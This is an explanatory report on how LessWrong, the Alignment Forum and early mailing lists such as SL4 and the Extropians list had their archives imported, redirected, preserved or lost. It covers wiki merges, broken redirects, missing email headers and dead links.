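Lenses had a somewhat different purpose on Arbital. One commenter supposed that a lens was one person's opinionated view of a topic, but another replied that Arbital had used lenses for different audiences, such as programmers, decision theorists and the general public. Several people disliked the word "lens" and proposed "version", "variant" or "perspective" instead. Their disagreement reflects a real ambiguity, because readers can't tell from a tab whether to expect an easier explanation or a rival opinion.

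The argument about authors is sound only if there are authors. The team member who made it conceded that a wiki first has to get people to care about it. *What's up with Arbital?* acknowledges that Arbital couldn't find enough writers, even though it had lenses. Lenses have a better chance on LessWrong, which has many more readers and writers than Arbital ever did. The Solomonoff page shows little sign of this so far, since all three of its tabs still held old text eight months after the import. The page listed the main text first, although it had a score of 3 and the dialogue had 11, so likes evidently don't reorder everything. The scores are too small to show which version readers prefer, especially since each like counts for several points.

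Lenses were still worth having for the import alone. They put the easy explanation back beside the hard one and gave the team somewhere to keep LessWrong's own entries. The case for claims is weaker, but they make some of the old text easier to understand. In the discussion of orthogonality, Christiano was surprised at how confident the voters were and thought 99% was far too high, which means little to readers who can't see the votes. The summary of another page, "Methodology of foreseeable difficulties", explains what the page's "approval rating" refers to. Sentences like these were written for Arbital's software and become puzzling in a copy that lacks its features.

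### Do old arbital.com links lead to the new pages?

In its announcement, the team promised that arbital.com links would redirect to "the corresponding pages on LessWrong" once Yudkowsky had signed off. The team warned in a footnote that getting his approval might require substantial changes to the features and design, and that there was no fixed timeline, "but hopefully within a few weeks". Waiting for Yudkowsky was reasonable, because the redirect would in effect retire the original site and he was the person most likely to notice what was missing from the replacement.

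In July 2026, about 17 months later, *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* still described the redirects as something the team was going to do. That is weak evidence that they weren't working, because people seldom update old announcements. But it does mean the redirects have no confirmed start date.

LessWrong has nevertheless done the hardest part of redirecting Arbital's old links, which is matching the old addresses to the new ones. Arbital's address for the Solomonoff article ended in "solomonoff_induction", with an underscore. LessWrong normally uses hyphens, but it also serves the page under the old spelling. The orthogonality page opens under "1y", the short code Arbital gave it. Lenses have kept their codes too. For example, on the imported page that introduces Arbital, the LessWrong address of a lens contains an Arbital code. For ordinary pages, a redirect would need to do little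 more than replace arbital.com with LessWrong's domain and "/p/" with "/w/".

Some older links to lenses would need extra work. In one of his imported comments on orthogonality, Yudkowsky links to an arbital.com address ending in a 19-digit lens number instead of the usual short code. A simple redirect rule might take readers to the right article but the wrong tab. On the Solomonoff page, they would see two paragraphs of definitions instead of the hour-long dialogue.

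LessWrong has its own reason to finish the work, because its pages still send readers to the old domain. Two posts listed under Solomonoff induction, the 2017 link and Ngo's excerpt, give arbital.com as their source. The import preserved the dialogue but didn't change where those posts lead. Until the redirects are confirmed, a reader whose Arbital link fails can try putting the name or code that follows "/p/" after "/w/" on LessWrong.

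## How were the old LessWrong wiki and the Agent Foundations Forum moved?

The LessWrong team moved both onto its own software, the forum in 2018 with MIRI's help and the wiki in 2020. The people in charge of the old sites wanted the moves and could supply the data, so nobody had to scrape a failing site, as emmab did with Arbital. Almost all the text survived. Most of the trouble came after each automated import, in work that needed human judgement and in redirects that somebody had to maintain.

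### How one person sorted 600 wiki pages

The old wiki was a companion to the first version of LessWrong and ran on MediaWiki. According to its front page, which LessWrong has kept, a concept could get a new entry only if at least one promoted article had discussed it and another article had later referred to it. By 2020 the wiki was much less active than the main site, but it still had about 2,000 page views a day.

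The second version of LessWrong had tags for posts, each with a page containing a description and a list of the tagged posts. The team wanted the old wiki entries to appear in the main site's search, to pop up as previews when a reader pointed at a link, and to work as tags where suitable. It also hoped that people would keep the entries up to date once they were on an active site.

Ruby, a member of the team, went through about 600 pages and recorded decisions about them in a spreadsheet. A program then imported 573 pages containing 266,000 words, which is close to the number Yudkowsky alone wrote on Arbital. The old wiki's front page shows a count of 564 articles, probably because MediaWiki doesn't count every page as an article.

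Ruby, in *Pages Imported from the Old Wiki*, listed all the imported pages by the treatment they received.

| Treatment | Pages | When it applied | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tag | 76 | The concept was useful as a label for posts, and LessWrong had no tag for it | Seed AI; Astronomical waste; Timeless decision theory |
| Merge | 111 | LessWrong already had a tag for the same concept | Orthogonality thesis; AI boxing; Dark Arts |
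| Wiki-only page | 386 | The subject was too minor, too close to another one, or not really a concept | Utility indifference; Nanny AI; a chat log from April 2009 |

Two-thirds of the pages became wiki-only, so users couldn't attach them to posts. This was mainly to avoid near-duplicate tags. If a search returned five nearly identical tags, people would choose one at random or apply them all. Ruby preferred one tag for each cluster of ideas that linked to the related pages. For example, "Whole brain emulation" became a tag, while "Brain emulation roadmap" and "Emulation argument for human-level AI" became wiki-only pages.

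Some of the sorting looks odd. Timeless and ambient decision theory, two proposals for how an agent should choose when others can predict its choice, both became tags. Updateless decision theory became a wiki-only page, though it is closely related to both and at least as well known as the ambient version. An administrator could fix mistakes like this by changing one checkbox, which turned a wiki-only page into a tag.

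The team was much less selective about what to import. It planned to turn the old wiki off eventually, so Ruby aimed to keep anything of substance, "even if it is a strange fit for the new wiki". The imports include content warnings for a Harry Potter fan novel, a page called "Frustrated Lesswrong guy", and what look like two copies of the wiki's own "about" page. Importing too much was better than importing too little, since text takes so little space to store.

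The automatic import left small errors. The list contains the titles "I Don'T Know" and "Yudkowsky's 84Th Law", apparently because a program capitalised every word without allowing for apostrophes and numbers. Some links also failed to convert, and volunteers had to repair them by hand.

Volunteers rewrote some of the text too. The team asked them to improve the first paragraph of each page, which readers see in a preview, so the opening of an imported page may date from 2020 or later. One volunteer asked whether to remove the old lists of recommended posts, since each tag now had an automatic list. Ruby said to keep only the best posts, such as the one that introduced a term.

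### What a merge did to "Dark Arts"

The 111 merges took the most work. A program first copied the old wiki page's revisions and put them before the tag's own, so that the two pages had one continuous history. A person then combined the two texts, choosing the better version wherever they conflicted. Until then, the page showed only the tag's text, and readers could see the old wiki's text only by opening the history.

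For example, LessWrong has an entry on *Dark Arts*, its term for deceptive or manipulative ways of persuading people. In the entry's history, revision numbers begin with 0.0 for revisions from the old wiki and with 1 for the tag's own. The last revision from the old wiki made a trivial change to a list of blog posts. The next revision, the tag's first, appears to add 411 characters and delete 3,053.

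The software was comparing two texts that different people had written on different sites and displaying the difference as an edit, although nobody had deleted anything. A commenter on the announcement reasonably thought the import had lost the missing material, and pointed to the old page's discussion of persuasion technology and a passage on online communities in the groupthink entry. Ruby replied that the merges were unfinished, and admitted that the history display made the change look intentional.

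The hidden part of "Dark Arts" was longer than the visible text. It argued that slides and specialist vocabulary put the speaker in charge and make it hard for an audience to object. It then speculated about machines that could read and control thoughts after a technological singularity. It called this scenario paranoid, but pointed out that discussing it could attract funding for safe AI research.

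The reader suggested moving such material to separate wiki-only pages, so that people who only wanted a tag would get a short description. Ruby disagreed and wanted a single page for each topic, however long, since the site could hide everything after the opening behind a "Read More" button. A single page is probably better for preservation too, because a separate page with few links to it can become as hard to find as an old revision.

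A later editor restored 2,931 characters to "Dark Arts" in one revision. The present version, LessWrong's *Dark Arts* as GreaterWrong displays it, has the material on persuasion technology under its own heading, but omits the old wiki's definition and its remark that these techniques are especially common in sales, politics and religion. The merging editor evidently preferred the tag's opening, which other editors had reworked several times and one had marked "FIXME: This definition is wrong". The merge lost nothing permanently, since the old opening remains in the page history, but few people look for a definition there.

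At one count, 75 of the 111 pages still had to be merged, so volunteers had finished about a third. The team built a dashboard that listed the remaining pages and opened a Slack group for people willing to help. It later announced that the import was complete after dozens of hours of manual work. The announcement came no later than 3 June 2021, when LessWrong's *Pages Imported from the Old Wiki*, which describes the import as complete, was last edited. Further down, the same page still describes the merges as "getting underway" and includes a request for help.

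### The page that nobody marked, and the wiki that is still online

The program did not import about thirty of the pages that Ruby reviewed. Most were omitted deliberately, but "Adversarial process" was omitted by accident. A reader found its absence strange because LessWrong had imported "Adversarial collaboration", which is arguably a special case of the same idea. Ruby found no mark beside the page in the spreadsheet, accepted the blame and offered to import it.

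The offer seems not to have been carried out, since "Adversarial process" is not on the list of imported pages. The loss is small, because the page is still readable on the old wiki and has only four short paragraphs on how opposing sides can arrive at the truth in courts, prediction markets and Wikipedia's editing disputes. But the mistake would have been easy to prevent. In Ruby's spreadsheet, a blank could mean either that a page had been rejected or that nobody had considered it. If every page had needed an explicit yes or no, a search for blanks would have found this one.

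Another team member told the same reader that the team would probably never import most of the remaining pages, because some were "pretty random and low-quality", but would keep them accessible and add any page that somebody missed.

LessWrong has kept that promise so far. It was still serving pages from the separate "old wiki" address in November 2025, five years after the import began. A notice on the front page describes the wiki as deprecated and "a historical artifact", and directs readers to the full list of tags on the main site. The original welcome text directly below it still invites readers to create an account and write new articles.

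The team has therefore not carried out its plan to turn off the old wiki, and there are good reasons to leave it running. It is the only convenient place to read the omitted pages, and anyone who doubts a merge can compare the result with the original. But somebody has to maintain an old MediaWiki installation for a few dozen minor pages and some historians. Saving the whole wiki as plain web pages would take less work and would remove the misleading invitation to edit.

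### The Agent Foundations Forum

The forum was smaller and more specialised. MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) presented it as a place to discuss the problems in MIRI's technical research agenda. By 2018 its design had made it hard to maintain and unwelcoming to new researchers. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason and choose, had also become one of several approaches to alignment, and MIRI and the LessWrong team wanted people working on the others to join the discussion.

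After several months of talks, they agreed to build a successor from LessWrong's code. The July 2018 beta contained some posts copied from LessWrong and new ones by participants in a MIRI summer programme. The old forum's content was added in time for the launch on 29 October.

In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka wrote that the team had worked with MIRI to import all the content of the Agent Foundations Forum and to forward every old address to the matching page on the new site. The old forum would shut down over the following weeks. Contributors should already have received an email about the import of their writing, and those who hadn't could contact the team through a chat box.

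The emails were a courtesy and a sensible precaution, because someone who wrote five posts on a forum will notice if one is missing or appears under the wrong name. Checking an import this way is easy with a small group of authors. It would have been much harder with the old wiki, where hundreds of people may have edited the pages over eleven years.

The emails probably also helped match authors to accounts. The Alignment Forum shares its accounts with LessWrong, so each imported post needed a LessWrong account as its owner, and some of the old forum's contributors may never have used LessWrong. Neither team seems to have published a count of posts left without a proper author.

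There is better evidence that the comments survived. The old forum gave each comment its own address, and a reader later confirmed that these addresses led to the right comments on the new site, so the import can't have saved the comments only as a block of text under each post. The comments are worth having. For example, "Exploiting EDT" describes a weakness of evidential decision theory, which tells an agent to choose whatever action would be the best news. A researcher can exploit such an agent by charging it for good news. One commenter points out that an agent who foresaw this would send the researcher's emails to its spam folder, which is still odd behaviour but would cost the agent much less.

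Formulas should also have survived fairly well, because the old forum stored articles as plain text, with each formula written between dollar signs in LaTeX, the standard typesetting language for mathematics. Any site that can display LaTeX can use such a source with little conversion. Posts with macros, which are abbreviations that an author defines once and then uses throughout, were the riskiest. If an import loses a macro's definition, every formula that uses it breaks.

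Writing new mathematics was a bigger problem at first. During the beta, one researcher who relied heavily on macros reported that an equation containing only definitions became invisible and impossible to edit, and that a copied equation stayed linked to the original, so editing one changed the other. On the old forum, authors could write a paper in their usual LaTeX editor and paste it in, but the new editor gave them no access to the source. The team then added LaTeX to the site's plain-text editor, which largely restored the old way of working.

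The move also made a specialist discussion that had been on its own site part of a much larger one, where newcomers could find it more easily. Habryka explained that anything new on the Alignment Forum would automatically appear on LessWrong, where anyone could comment, while only members could comment on the forum itself. Members could promote good comments from LessWrong to the forum. The two sites show separate scores for the same post, one from all voters and one from forum members.

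### How the forwarded links broke

The redirects for the old forum worked at first and then failed without the team noticing. Vivek Hebbar complained in *Vivek Hebbar's Shortform* that agentfoundations.org links no longer worked, which broke references in many posts on decision theory. A team member was surprised, said they had definitely set up a redirect, and guessed that something had broken in the last few months.

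Another reader supplied an example that shows where the fault was. On the old forum, the address of "Exploiting EDT" ended in "item?id=32". Its new address contains a code of 24 letters and digits followed by the title. A reader with the old link therefore needs two redirects:

1. The first replaces the old domain with that of the Alignment Forum and leaves "item?id=32" unchanged.
2. The second looks up number 32 in a table and sends the reader to the new address of that post.

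The first redirect still worked, but the second didn't, so readers reached an Alignment Forum address that had no page. The team fixed the problem after seeing the example, and the reader confirmed that links to posts and comments worked again.

The posts were online the whole time, which made the failure hard to detect from inside the site. The developers use the new addresses every day and have no reason to click on a link from 2015. A weekly automatic test of a few dozen old links would have caught the failure, and such a test would take an afternoon to write.

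The long code in the new address shows when the post was imported. It has the form of an identifier from MongoDB, a common database program, and the first eight characters of such an identifier encode when it was created. For "Exploiting EDT", that time is 19:17 UTC on 29 October 2018, the day of the launch. Ordinary LessWrong posts have shorter, 17-character codes, so a reader can often recognise a post from the old forum by its address alone.

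### LessWrong's own move, and the EA Forum's

The team already had experience from moving LessWrong itself to new software in late 2017, when Trike Apps, which had hosted the first version, supplied copies of the database. The team tried hard not to break links from other sites. It used Google Analytics, which records which pages people visit and how they get there, to see which of the old site's addresses were in use, and made sure the new site could handle them.

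This method works well for popular links but poorly for rare ones. If nobody follows a footnote link in an old paper while the developers are watching, that link's address won't appear in the figures. A complete list of old addresses from the database would cover both.

Some readers wanted a stronger guarantee. One suggested keeping a static copy of the old site at a separate address and redirecting old links there, or failing that to the Wayback Machine. Another objected that the Wayback Machine might have missed some pages, saved others before the last comments arrived, or failed to capture long discussions that appeared only when a visitor clicked "load more comments". This reader also noticed that the new site lacked the questions and results of the old polls, and asked the team to keep the original database. The team said it would keep several copies.

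The switch also left behind one post, published during the move or shortly before it, but carried over some of its comments. The team created a page called "Orphaned comments container" to hold them. Judging by the comments, the post announced that its author had started a LessWrong-branded server on Mastodon, a network similar to Twitter. Several people objected that the author should have consulted the site's founders first, and several congratulated the author for trying something.

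The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement that also carries much writing on AI risk, moved the following year. It ran on software based on the first LessWrong's, and Trike Apps was going to stop hosting it at the end of 2018. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which had taken over the forum, considered repairing the old software, but Trike said it was brittle and would be hard to run anywhere else. CEA chose LessWrong's new code instead, partly because the LessWrong team had already moved data out of a nearly identical system. CEA expected this experience to let it avoid broken links and a separate archive for old posts.

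CEA planned to transfer posts, comments, accounts and karma, and to redirect old links to the new domain. Karma mattered because votes would be weighted as on LessWrong, so a strong vote would count for six points from a user with 1,000 karma and one point from a newcomer. CEA also intended to lock the old forum against new posts before the switch. Such a lock would have prevented the loss of LessWrong's Mastodon announcement.

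The software behind LessWrong and the EA Forum lasted less than a decade. LessWrong converted its code to a newer framework in 2025, with the help of very large AI-generated changes, and the EA Forum began a different rebuild in 2026. Etherington (2026) explained in *EA Forum Update* that the forum's old code was expensive to run and slow to repair. CEA is replacing it one page type at a time. The first release covered a little over 80% of the forum's traffic, and the rest should take another 12 to 18 months.

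Readers soon found faults in the new pages. The software treated dollar signs in one comment as the start of a formula, which Etherington fixed the same day. Some posts in a series lost their "next" and "previous" buttons. Another user, who couldn't cross-post to LessWrong, used the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol to trace the error to requests that went to the new program when only the old one could answer them. Much the same fault broke the Agent Foundations Forum's links, and it is likely to recur while two programs share one site. CEA has less than one full-time engineer for the forum, so it will depend on users to report broken links and features.

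## Where are the messages of SL4 and the other early mailing lists now?

Most of the messages are still online, largely because one subscriber, Wei Dai, kept copies. He serves the SL4 messages and the older Extropians messages from his own domain. The archives of extropy-chat and everything-list are still growing on the services that run those lists. The main thing missing is SL4's raw mail. Without it, people have had to work from web pages, which leave out part of each message and are awkward to search, combine or move.

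### The proposal to close SL4

SL4 split off from the Extropians list. According to *my recollection of how this all got started*, a former member's account, Yudkowsky argued that most people can't think coherently about technology too many "shock levels" beyond what they already know. He started SL4 to discuss the most shocking level, and its biggest subject was artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human mental abilities. LessWrong's *history of less wrong* dates SL4 to about 2001, but the list's first email went out in February 2000.

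A long message from October 2004, *The Future of Human Evolution* (Wilson, 2004), shows the kind of conversation the list had. Wilson thanked the philosopher Nick Bostrom for an essay on how evolution could lead to dystopia, then answered at least seven other people on consciousness, free will and AI. He discussed Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should work out what people would want if they were wiser and better informed, and worried that the process might discard something people value without anyone noticing. He dismissed speculation about the legal consequences of AI as an "SL3-" topic, meaning it was not shocking enough for the list.

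The list declined for several reasons. According to LessWrong's history, Yudkowsky was often frustrated by the other members' reasoning. He tried to teach them Bayes' theorem, failed, and went largely quiet to work on AI safety directly. From late 2006, Overcoming Bias was an easier place to talk. One commenter there later said he didn't mind subscribing to a mailing list, but thought many of his potential readers would. Gwern, another subscriber, was more bothered by SL4's repetition and weak moderation.

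On 13 March 2011 Gwern suggested on the SL4 list that somebody formally close it, turn off the mailing software and publish the messages as a tarball (a single archive file). The few people who replied disagreed with one another. He then posted activity figures for other sites, which showed that LessWrong was about a thousand times as active as SL4. He later raised the matter on LessWrong and promised to leave SL4 after a month. When he left, he reported that only spam had arrived since his last email.

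The discussion on LessWrong soon moved from the list to its archive. One reader didn't mind if SL4 closed, but asked that the messages stay online so people could still link to each one. Rolf Nelson had first posted his idea for deterring a hostile AI on SL4, and Justin Corwin had reported there on his AI-box experiments, in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. A tarball would have preserved these messages, but nobody can link to a message inside a compressed file. Another reader asked why sl4.org couldn't stay as it was, since its pages were flat HTML and didn't need a working mailing list.

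Gwern had kept his request small on purpose. He thought that if he asked for a dump first and closure afterwards, the busy people in charge would do neither. He also knew that the Wayback Machine had copied the archive up to February 2009, so most of the messages already had a backup.

Dai offered to import the messages into Google Groups, which he expected to last, if somebody sent him the whole list as an mbox file. His own saved mail went back only to 2002, and the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates his first SL4 thread to the same year. He made the same offer for the Extropians list. Other readers liked the idea, but nobody sent him an mbox file. A compressed copy of sl4.org, dated 15 May 2011, was already on Dropbox, but it looked to Dai like a scrape, and he didn't want to turn thousands of web pages back into email. He had asked Yudkowsky for the raw archive a few years earlier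 and received no reply.

Dai's import would have made SL4 much easier to search. It would have helped less with links to messages, because Google Groups gives each message a new address, so existing links would still have depended on sl4.org.

### What a web page leaves out of an email

Two emails from 2006 show why Dai wanted the raw mail. *Two draft papers* (Yudkowsky, 2006) announced drafts of two book chapters, one on cognitive biases and one on AI risk, and a saved copy of the message still has its header lines. A month earlier, Yudkowsky (2006) told SL4 in *Anti-singularity spam* that popular futurism was too broken for him to repair. Dai's site has that message as a web page, with much less information at the top. The table also covers extropy-chat, whose web archive uses different software.

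| Detail | Saved email | SL4 web page | extropy-chat web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Name and address | Name and address | Name, and an address with "at" for the @ sign |
| Time | Sender's local time, with its offset from UTC | US Mountain Time | UTC |
| Recipients | All of them | Not shown | Not shown |
| Message identifier | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |
| Character set | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |

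The recipients matter most to a historian. Yudkowsky addressed the announcement to SL4 and copied it to seven other addresses, most of them mailing lists. Someone who saw only the SL4 web page would think it went only to SL4 and have no reason to look for replies elsewhere. At least one important reply, *Two draft papers* (Hanson, 2006), is in the extropy-chat archive. In it, Hanson praised the chapter on biases but objected that Yudkowsky hadn't explained why a single, fairly isolated AI should suddenly go from negligible to overwhelming power. The two men debated that question at length on Overcoming Bias in late 2008.

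Without the identifiers, a program that rebuilds threads has to compare subjects, quotations and times. Comparing times requires care because the same message can have several correct times, depending on the time zone. Yudkowsky sent his announcement at 9:33 AM by his own clock, Hanson's reply quotes it as a message of 12:33 PM, and the two web archives would show 10:33 and 16:33.

The loss is smaller than it looks, because hypermail, the program that made SL4's web pages, normally stores identifiers in hidden HTML comments. A careful converter can recover those, but not the recipients, which hypermail doesn't normally store there.

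Some damage is visible in the text itself. *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (Loosemore, 2006) reposts an old reply to Yudkowsky about an experiment in which most people thought a woman was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The passage Loosemore was answering states the rule that two things together can't be more probable than one of them alone, but the web page shows it as "p(A & B) ? p(A)", with a question mark where the "less than or equal to" sign should be.

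It's hard to say how the sign was lost. Yudkowsky's announcement used ISO-8859-1, an older character set that doesn't include it, so his mail program may have replaced it before sending the message. Loosemore may have lost it when he copied the text, or hypermail may have dropped it when building the page. The original emails would probably show which of these happened. They would also date the reply, since the web page gives only the date of the repost, 26 August 2006.

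The mbox format can also make an author's own words look like a quotation. Each message in an mbox file starts with a line beginning with "From" and a space. Programs put a ">" in front of any line in the body that begins the same way, so that it isn't mistaken for the start of a new message, but ">" also marks quotations in email. In his 2004 message, Wilson quotes an opponent and then answers, "From the perspective of the majority of humanity, why should we care?" The web page has a ">" before "From", so the line looks like part of the quotation.

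This error suggests that the messages were in an mbox file, or had passed through a program that used the format, before they became web pages. Hypermail builds its pages from mail, and the footers on Dai's copy show that it ran in July 2013, so somebody probably still had the raw messages two years after Dai asked for them.

### Will sl4.org be gone by 2030?

When readers asked why sl4.org couldn't stay online, Gwern replied that the domain name alone would cost at least $8 a year and that he wanted the messages to last until 2070. He doubted that Yudkowsky would pay more than $600 for that, and guessed that the site would be gone by 2030.

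His total of $600 was a little high for the price he gave, since 59 years at $8 comes to $472. Keeping the domain from 2026 to 2070 would cost another $352 at $8 a year, or $528 at $12. Hosting adds little, because the archive is plain text pages that hardly anyone visits. Any organisation and most individuals could afford this.

A missed renewal is the more likely way to lose the site. Registrars sell a domain for at most ten years at a time, so keeping sl4.org until 2070 means renewing it several times. Each time, the reminder has to reach someone who still cares about the site and has a valid payment card.

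The sl4.org site was working in August 2021, when a reader downloaded all its messages, but its state in 2026 is less clear. Searches for SL4 messages now lead to Dai's copy instead. This is weak evidence that the original site has gone, because search engines often show only one of two identical pages. Gwern's guess also has more than three years left to come true.

The date matters much less for the text now, because Dai's copy would survive if sl4.org disappeared. Links to sl4.org would still break unless the owner redirected them first. Dai's copy also depends on somebody renewing a domain name.

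### The file that crashed a browser

The 2021 download began when Ngo (2021), in *SL4 in more legible format*, asked for a version of the archive that was easier to read, such as a single file, and offered to pay someone to make it.

One reader saved the page that lists all the messages by date and wrote a short Python program to download every message linked from it. The reader had to switch off the computer when the download was half finished. Afterwards the reader joined all the pages into a single 128 MiB HTML file, which crashed Firefox and made Chromium very slow.

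The text also contained stray codes, such as "\n" where a line should end, because the program had saved Python's representation of each page's bytes instead of the decoded text. One small change would fix this. The size was a more basic problem, because a browser tries to lay out a whole page at once, whereas a mail program can open an mbox file of the same size, index it and display one message at a time.

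The other, more promising answer to Ngo was to copy the site with wget, a standard downloading program, and then run hypetombox.pl, a script that converts hypermail's pages into an mbox file. Dai had hoped to avoid this conversion in 2011, and the script might have saved him most of the work. Nobody seems to have published the resulting file, though anyone could try the script on Dai's copy in an afternoon.

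### The Extropians archives and the gap between them

The Extropians messages are in two archives. Dai's covers the original list from July 1996. The archive of the list's successor, extropy-chat, is at lists.extropy.org and starts about a year and a half after Dai's ends. Adrian Tymes, who posted to both lists, explained that the old one had technical trouble and its members set it up again on a new platform. He considered extropy-chat practically the same list, and pointed out that many of the same people posted there from the first month.

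The gap in the archives probably falls in 2002 and 2003, although discussion continued during that time. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists three threads that Dai started on the Extropians list in 2003, including one on the cost of weapons inspections in Iraq and one called "a simulated utilitarian", so some mail from the period has survived somewhere. A subscriber who kept their old email could probably supply much of the rest.

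The list's first five years have no archive, but the magazine *Extropy* is a partial substitute because it shows what the same people were writing about then. Deku-shrub, who works on a transhumanist wiki called H+Pedia, pieced together most of the early issues, from 1988 to 1996. The Extropy Institute's own website was by then "very slow and broken".

Boyd Kane's searchable version, from 2026, combines the two archives. Kane built it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and described it in *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. It first held the old list's 130,000 messages, written by about 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. After Tymes told him about extropy-chat, Kane added its messages, bringing the total to 256,000. He says the combined archive spans 20 years, but the earliest messages are from 1996, so that figure must be loose if the additions run to the present.

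The site's main novelty is a map of the messages. A language model converted each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A program called UMAP then turned each list into a position on a flat map, where messages on the same subject tend to be close together. When a reader points at a message, the site highlights the rest of its thread.

Kane also sorted the messages into labelled clusters, partly because his small server can't run a search by meaning. Someone interested in early arguments about AI can open a cluster without knowing which words people used in 1997. Readers can also follow a thread, filter by keyword tags or see everything one author wrote. The site also has links to the Wayback Machine and a glossary that defines terms such as GMI ("guaranteed minimal income") when the reader points at them. Maxwell Tabarrok had none of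 these tools when he read the old list for *a double feature on the extropians* in 2023.

Kane tidied how messages display quotations, which makes long exchanges easier to read. But the program has to decide which lines are quotations, and a stray ">" like the one in Wilson's message could make it credit a sentence to the wrong person. It is safer to check an old message against the plain archive before quoting it. Kane has said he can't promise regular updates, so extropy-chat's own archive remains the place to look for new messages.

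### everything-list and two lists that are harder to reach

Dai announced everything-list on the Extropians' mailing list on 15 January 1998, so the record of its founding is in the Extropians' archive. According to Timelines Wiki, everything-list was about modal realism, the view that all possible worlds are as real as this one. If that is true, there may be many copies of each person, which makes it hard to say what anyone should expect to see next or how they should choose.

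Dai seems to have first proposed one answer, now called UDASSA, there in January 1999. It is a way of assigning probabilities to being one observer rather than another. His message was a reply under the subject "consciousness based on information or computation?", which doesn't indicate its later importance. He reposted two of his 2007 messages on the theory to LessWrong, where many more people were likely to see them.

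everything-list is still active on Google Groups, so Dai's trust in that service has been justified so far. In a recent thread, Clark, in *A Social Network For AI Agents, although humans are free to observe*, passed on an AI agent's account of switching from one company's model to another's. The agent wrote that it was no longer the same agent but was "still someone". The list's members were arguing about much the same thing in the 1990s, with human copies in place of AI models.

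Messages from two smaller lists, one-logic and decision-theory-workshop, are harder to find. The reader who asked for linkable messages in 2011 complained that Dai's work was scattered and named both lists among the places where he had written. Dai replied that Google Groups had most of his posts outside LessWrong, SL4 and the Extropians list, and these may include his messages to both smaller lists. But neither list seems to have a well-known public archive, and the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* omits both from its table of where he published. The workshop may have been a private working group whose members never meant to publish their messages.

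### The emails that Bill Hibbard kept

Some of the best copies of SL4 messages are on Bill Hibbard's pages at the University of Wisconsin, with some also on Google Sites. Hibbard saved them from his dispute with Yudkowsky, the list's founder, whose draft chapter on AI risk used a passage from Hibbard's 2001 paper as an example of a dangerous idea.

Hibbard proposed that a superintelligent AI should learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and treat it as a reward. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI might fill the world with molecular smiley faces. *Two draft papers* (Hibbard, 2006) calls this inconsistent, because a system clever enough to rule the world could surely tell a smiley face from a human being.

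Yudkowsky agreed that an AI could tell smiley faces from human smiles, but said that this wasn't the issue. Suppose an AI learns from examples in which human smiles are good and dogs, cats and boats are not. Years later it sees smiley faces, and nothing in its new surroundings determines which group they belong to. The AI may have sorted the original examples by a rule quite different from the one its makers intended. Hibbard answered that an AI rewarded for agreeing with people about how to classify such things would learn to classify them as people do. This is an early and unusually clear version of a dispute that AI researchers still have.

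The exchange also shows that Hibbard wanted Yudkowsky to quote his 2004 paper in the chapter instead, because he no longer thought that an AI's recognition of emotions should be fixed in advance. Yudkowsky refused because the older passage was easier for outsiders to understand, but he offered a footnote mentioning the newer paper and linking to Hibbard's reply.

Hibbard saved raw emails, so their headers show which lists received each one. He sent his message of 5 June 2006 to SL4 and copied it to three other lists, including extropy-chat. Three days later he answered another subscriber, Robin Lee Powell, on SL4 alone. By 15 June he was copying in the other lists again. Anyone reading only the extropy-chat archive would miss the SL4-only part of the dispute and see no sign that it was missing.

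A program that reads the Wisconsin files as HTML will drop most of the email addresses, because they are in angle brackets and look like tags. It will keep the identifier of Yudkowsky's announcement, which is also in angle brackets, because it starts with a digit and HTML tags start with a letter.

### The deletion of Yahoo Groups

Three of the addresses on Yudkowsky's 2006 announcement belonged to Yahoo Groups, a free service that hosted mailing lists and their archives. In October 2019, users had about two months to save their messages before Yahoo deleted all the archives on 14 December. The announcement survives elsewhere, but replies sent only to those three groups are probably gone unless a member saved them.

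*Archiving Yahoo Groups* (2019), a post by a blogger whose own communities had mostly left the service, is mainly about the loss of the archives. It describes old text conversations as close to ideal for historians because they are easy to skim and search. One example is the early history of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Its first blog posts and their comments were safe, but its mailing list was on Yahoo.

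The post explains how to save a Yahoo group with a free program that downloads the messages one at a time and stores each in a numbered file. Yahoo tended to block anyone who requested too many messages, usually for less than three hours, after which the program could continue where it had stopped. For a private group, a member had to copy login details from a browser into the program. Another script turned the files into one web page per year.

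The blogger saved five groups, four of them about folk dancing. The GiveWell group and one of the dance groups had public archives, so their copies went online. The blogger kept the other three private but offered them to former members and anyone else with a good reason to see them.

Sometimes a message failed to download and the program stopped. *Archiving Yahoo Groups* recommends creating an empty file with that message's number, so that the program treats the message as already downloaded and moves on. The user then has to delete the empty file, because it causes an error when the other script builds the web pages. After that, the only trace of the missing message is a skipped number in a folder of several thousand files. Listing the failures in a short text file beside the archive would show later readers that those messages had existed.

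## How many links in older alignment writing are dead, and can they be repaired?

Nobody seems to have published a full count of dead links for LessWrong, MIRI's papers or any other large body of alignment writing. Studies of other websites suggest that roughly half of the external links in posts from the late 2000s are dead, but that is a guess. Many of the missing pages still exist in the Wayback Machine or at a new address, so the links can often be repaired, but the work is tedious, and usually only the author or the site's owner can edit the old page.

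### Two partial counts

The nearest thing to a count is in *96 bad links in the sequences*, a LessWrong post by Alexandros from before the Singularity Institute became MIRI. Alexandros had written a scraper for Yudkowsky's main essays, 702 posts with about 918,000 words, and used it to check their links to overcomingbias.com. It found 96 bad links, four of which later turned out to be fine. Some of the remaining 92 led to an error page. Others had once pointed to a particular comment and now opened only the article above it, which is annoying when the comment is part of the argument.

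The check covered one domain, and the post doesn't give the number of working links to that domain, so the 92 can't be converted to a percentage. One commenter regularly ran a link checker on gwern.net but had never tried it on LessWrong because it would probably find too many broken links to be useful.

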